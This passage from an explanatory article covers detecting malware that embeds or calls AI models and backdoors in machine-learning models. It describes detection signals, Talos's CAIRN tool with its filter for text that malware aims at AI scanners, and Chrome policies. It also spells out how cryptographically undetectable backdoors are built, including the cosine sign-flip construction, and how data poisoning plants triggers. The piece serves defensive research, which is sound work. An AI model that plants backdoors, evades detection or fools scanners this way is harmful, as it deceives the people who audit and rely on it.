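3. If D outputs "virus", V infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", V infects another program, so it is one.
4. D is wrong about V either way, so D can't exist.

Watching what programs do, instead of reading them, doesn't solve the problem. Cohen's example is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which is legitimate but counts as a virus by his definition. Whether it does anything unusual depends on what someone gives it to compile, so a detector would have to judge that input, which is another program.

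Antivirus software is still useful, because the proof only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can find any particular virus, for example by looking for a distinctive first line. But the attacker can then change that line, and the defender has to update the detector. (A later result, which 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs with Cohen's, is less encouraging. Some viruses change their form in such a way that no detector can recognise all their versions without also raising false alarms.)

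For practical use, Cohen advised accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms in exchange for catching many viruses. He suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use, since these reveal the most, and reporting them once they pass a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but this limits how much the virus can do. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise argues for methods that work well in practice even though none can work in theory.

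A hidden model should be easier to find than a classic virus in one respect, because it is much larger. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 4,000 bytes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, about the smallest that can write simple attack programs with any reliability, takes up nearly 200,000 times as much.

### What a hidden model reveals

A program that uses a language model has to give it instructions, usually in plain language. CLOSEDQUORUM's file contained instructions for its four models to act as malware strategists. An attacker can encrypt the instructions, but the program has to decrypt them before a model can use them, so the readable text will be in the computer's memory at least briefly.

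The access keys for an AI company's service often begin with the same few characters, which makes them easy to search for. A local model needs no key, but its weights and processor use may reveal it. When Fleshman and Lucas ran Chrome's built-in model on a Windows laptop, it loaded about 3 GB of weights into the graphics chip's memory.

A worm that carries its own model has to send gigabytes to every new machine. If it splits the model across several devices, the constant traffic between them, for example between a television box and a router, would also look odd. The table shows which kinds of concealment each signal can reveal.

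| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in plain language | Programs that consult, bring or borrow a model | Encrypted instructions, unless someone examines the memory at the right time |
| Access keys | Programs that consult a company's model | Local models, and malware that uses the victim's own AI account |
| Calls to an AI company | Programs that consult a company's model, directly or through an installed assistant | Local models, and calls that look like a colleague's normal use |
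| Gigabytes of weights on disk or in memory | Programs that bring their own model | Borrowed models, whose weights are supposed to be there |
| Heavy processor use | Local models while they are running | Short tasks, and work done while the owner is away |
| Large transfers between devices | Worms that copy their weights, and models split across machines | Models that arrived inside an installer |

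None of these signals would reveal the other two kinds of concealment, in which the owner downloads a model on purpose and something is wrong with it, because the owner expects to see the weights and the heavy processor use. Antivirus software can look for ordinary malware in the file. But if the harmful behaviour is in the weights, there may be nothing on the machine to find until the behaviour appears.

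The way the Toronto worm spread left other traces. Guan and colleagues list regular messages back to earlier copies through unusual network ports, new login keys installed automatically, and the same stolen passwords tried on one machine after another. A company can watch for all of these without knowing that a model is involved. But this worm did not try to hide, and the researchers warn that an attacker could use the same model to work out how to avoid detection.

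### Searching for traces of AI

In September 2026 Cisco Talos released CAIRN, the tool it had used to find CLOSEDQUORUM. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), the tool looks for traces that attackers leave when they build AI into malware. It searches records about files, such as text extracted from them, what they did in a test environment, and how antivirus products labelled them. It never downloads or runs the malware.

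CAIRN has up to 24 filters for choosing files to examine. One looks for the internet addresses of AI companies. Another looks for the names of programs and file formats used to run models locally, so it could find malware that brings its own model. A third looks for the kind of tool requests an agent makes, alongside terms associated with attacks.

There is also a filter for text that malware authors aim at AI scanners, for instance to make them classify a file as harmless. This trick seems to be spreading. Help Net Security reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches people to test companies' defences, and found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers. Text copied from one program to another may fool a scanner, but defenders can easily search for it.

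CAIRN then sorts its findings into three tiers:

| Tier | What CAIRN has found | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual traces, such as an AI company's address | The file has something to do with AI |
| 2 | Telling combinations, such as an AI company's address and a known way of controlling malware | The file may use AI for an attack |
| 3 | The confirmed characteristics of a named family of malware | The file belongs to that family |

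Many programs would reach the first tier, including harmless ones such as a recipe manager with an AI cooking assistant. The third tier should raise few false alarms, but it can only detect malware that someone has already studied. The second tier is therefore the most important for finding new malware, and it depends on how well its combinations distinguish criminals' programs from those of ordinary programmers.

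Fetterman writes that attackers "inevitably" leave these traces, which seems too strong. Attackers can encrypt the instructions and send requests through their own servers, so the AI company's address never appears. CAIRN may still get some evidence from the test environment if the malware runs normally there. CAIRN also works only on files that someone has collected and analysed, so it is better suited to researchers looking for new malware families than to a home user with one suspicious program.

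### Cutting off the model

When malware sends queries to a company's model, the company can close the account it uses, and every copy using that account stops getting answers. The company doesn't have to find any of the infected machines. This resembles shutting down a command server, except that the AI company already controls the server and doesn't need anyone's permission.

CLOSEDQUORUM makes this harder by using chatbots from four companies. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can keep running if one service is unavailable. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance of noticing and closing its account within a day. The chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That chance would rise if the first company to notice warned the others. Closing all four accounts would stop only one criminal's copies,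 since the malware's author apparently meant each customer to use his own keys.

CLOSEDQUORUM also depends on a fifth company, Discord. SC Media reports that the program sends the stolen data and a record of the models' decisions to the attacker through Discord's chat service. If Discord closed that channel, the program could keep stealing passwords, but the attacker wouldn't receive them. Malware without a command server can still depend on several outside services.

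A local model offers no such opportunity because, as Fleshman and Lucas point out, there is no key to cancel, no company checking requests for signs of abuse and, once the model is on the machine, no traffic to an AI company to block. Guan and colleagues call AI companies' safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs an open-weight model.

### Signals and settings for Chrome's model

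Chrome's model is a difficult case because its files are already on millions of computers and Google has signed the software that runs it. In November 2026, Fleshman and Lucas proposed three groups of signals for detecting an intruder who uses the model.

The first sign is how Chrome starts. People normally open it from an icon or a menu, while an intruder's script would start it directly, with a separate user profile and often without a visible window. The second is a local connection between Chrome and the script that started it. The third is a copy of the model's files in a profile that never downloaded them. All three signs concern how the intruder reaches the model. The model's answers are hardly visible from outside, and searching documents for passwords looks like a program reading files.

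In antivirus tests, Windows Defender flagged a larger version of the program, whose ability to take screenshots and move the mouse made it resemble a known attack kit. It missed a smaller version that had only the tools needed for the staged theft.

Organisations can also block the model through Chrome's policies, which are settings that an administrator applies to all the organisation's browsers. Fleshman and Lucas had found two ways to control the model from a script, one through Chrome's debugging connection and the other through an ordinary web page. They compared four Chrome policies against both.

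| Chrome policy | What it blocks | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled (off) | Both ways | Web apps that use the built-in AI stop working |
| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings (download not allowed) | Both ways, and it deletes the model | Chrome loses the features that use it |
| RemoteDebuggingAllowed (off) | Only the debugging connection | Tools that automate Chrome stop working |
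| DeveloperToolsAvailability (off) | Only the debugging connection | Programmers lose Chrome's tools for examining web pages |

The last two are poor choices here because they inconvenience programmers and leave the other way open. Chrome applies none of these restrictions when first installed. Fleshman and Lucas recommend disabling the model if nobody needs it. But an office whose staff use it to summarise confidential documents has a reason to keep it, because the documents stay on the computer. The office would then have to rely on the signals.

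The researchers did not test the signals on production logs, the records of computers in everyday use, so how well they would work is unknown. Companies that build websites often start Chrome from a script to test their pages, and these tests also use separate profiles and no visible window. At such a company, the first signal might appear thousands of times a day for innocent reasons, so it would be far less informative there than on an accountant's computer.

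Fleshman and Lucas also suggest changes that only browser makers can make. Chrome could alert users when something is using the model, as it does for the camera and microphone, and give administrators a record of which sites use it. It could also tie the model to the profile that downloaded it, so a copy wouldn't run elsewhere.

### Ten bad programs in a million

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take a large organisation with a million programs on its computers, ten of which contain a hidden model that works against the owner. A scanner catches 99% of the bad programs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will find 9.9 of the ten bad programs on average, and raise

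999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each takes five minutes to check, one person needs more than 20 weeks of full-time work to get through them all, and is likely to become careless long before the end.

Raising the 99% detection rate hardly helps, since the scanner already finds nearly all bad programs. The false alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 good programs.

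A second test can achieve much of this if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If it is equally accurate and examines only the flagged programs, about 10 bad and 100 good ones remain. A third such test leaves about 10 bad programs and one good one. But tests for hidden models are unlikely to be independent. An honest program with a built-in model has gigabytes of weights, instructions in plain language and heavy processor use, so all three tests could flag it.

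The organisation can also narrow the search before it scans anything. If only 1,000 of its programs contain a model, and all ten bad ones are among them, the same scanner raises about ten false alarms and finds about ten bad programs, so half of its alarms are real. This advantage shrinks as built-in models become common, and with 100,000 such programs the scanner would again raise about 1,000 false alarms. An accurate list of components would then help more than a better scanner, because the organisation could exclude models that a known publisher has declared and concentrate on the rest. Excluding them carries some risk, since a declared model can also be put to a hidden use.

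Judging by how few cases Talos has found, ten in a million may be far too high for most organisations at present.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to find than a program that behaves badly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these backdoors are impossible to find in practice.

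In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the model to approve any application by making tiny changes, such as altering the amount requested by a few cents. The company could sell this service to people who would otherwise be refused.

How well the company can hide the backdoor depends on what the bank can examine. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the two cases Goldwasser and colleagues consider. A black-box auditor can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. A white-box auditor also sees every weight and the training data, so a backdoor that this auditor can't find is much better hidden.

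The black-box version uses digital signatures like those used on software. The company adds a component that checks whether one part of each loan application is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the component overrides the model and approves the loan. An auditor could test the model for years without producing a valid signature by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this works with any model if secure digital signatures are possible, as nearly all cryptographers believe. But someone who examined the inside of the model might notice the extra component.

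The white-box version has no extra component to notice. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes a score for an application x:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The model approves the loan if the score is positive. The term gᵢ · x is the sum of each number in the application times the corresponding number in gᵢ. An honest company draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws the gᵢ so that every gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half.

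Adding k to an application then shifts each angle by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the score. An application that scored −3 now scores about +3, and the model approves it. To anyone without k, the numbers in the gᵢ look just like ordinary random numbers. The company can use the agreed training method and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

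The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Newer encryption standards rest on similar assumptions. An auditor with unlimited time could find k by trying every possibility. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, which relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

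These results rule out a general test for backdoors, but they apply to very few of the models people use today. The white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, whose random numbers follow a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an already trained model has no such distribution to compare it with, and that in a deeper network the hidden signal must also survive the later layers. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models by scrambling programs, but the method is far too slow to use.

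The white-box backdoor is also less useful to its owner than it seems. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get k. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, even an outsider who doesn't know k can efficiently find changes that fool the model at least as well.

Bogdanov and colleagues remove that weakness and extend the result to deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could, for example, cause a false match in a security system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than chance at telling whether the model has a backdoor. But the method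 requires a network whose first layer consists of random numbers that never change during training and whose later layers don't magnify or shrink differences too much, and chatbots aren't built this way.

The theory is more favourable to defenders when an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns about the trigger only from how the attacker labels examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a program that recognises the trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could be reconstructed.

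These examples are hard to get. A company that has just downloaded a model usually has no inputs that set off the backdoor and may not suspect that there is one. Kaneko says such examples come from deliberate attempts to attack the model or from investigations after an incident, so the method may help most after a backdoor has done some damage.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One of the researchers behind the 2022 proofs, Or Zamir, compares the alternative to hand-washing. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

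Further training may not remove a backdoor from a model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. They suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the results. This can cancel the effect of a tiny change, such as a few cents in a loan application, but only if the noise is larger than the change. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change, and enough noise to block that change may ruin the model's ordinary answers.

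A later paper offers stronger guarantees for some tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Imagine a calculator that adds and subtracts whole numbers up to some limit and starts again from zero when it passes the limit. It gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the calculator work out

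(x + u) + (y − u)

The answer should be the same, but the calculator has answered three different questions. The probability that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will be wrong at most about 1% of the time, and the user doesn't need to know which questions the calculator gets wrong.

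The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose a model estimates the value of houses, and the true value is close to a linear function of n features, such as floor area and age. An attacker can corrupt the estimate for one particular house, but if he corrupted many, the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. To value a house whose estimate looks suspicious, the model's owner picks two random points on a straight line with it, gets the model's estimates for those points, and extrapolates from them to the house. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of any corrupted estimates. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the result is almost independent of what the attacker did.

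The basic version loses accuracy. For most houses, the model's estimates have to be about 20 × n times as accurate as the answer the owner wants, where n is the number of features. With 50 features, an owner who would accept an error of $10,000 needs a model that is usually within $10. A better version loses less accuracy if the errors in the real data are harmless noise.

The method also works for more complicated formulas and for some yes-or-no decisions that depend on only a few features. In every case the defender has to know roughly what kind of rule the correct answers follow. Nobody knows such a rule for a request like "repair this server", so the method can't yet clean a language model.
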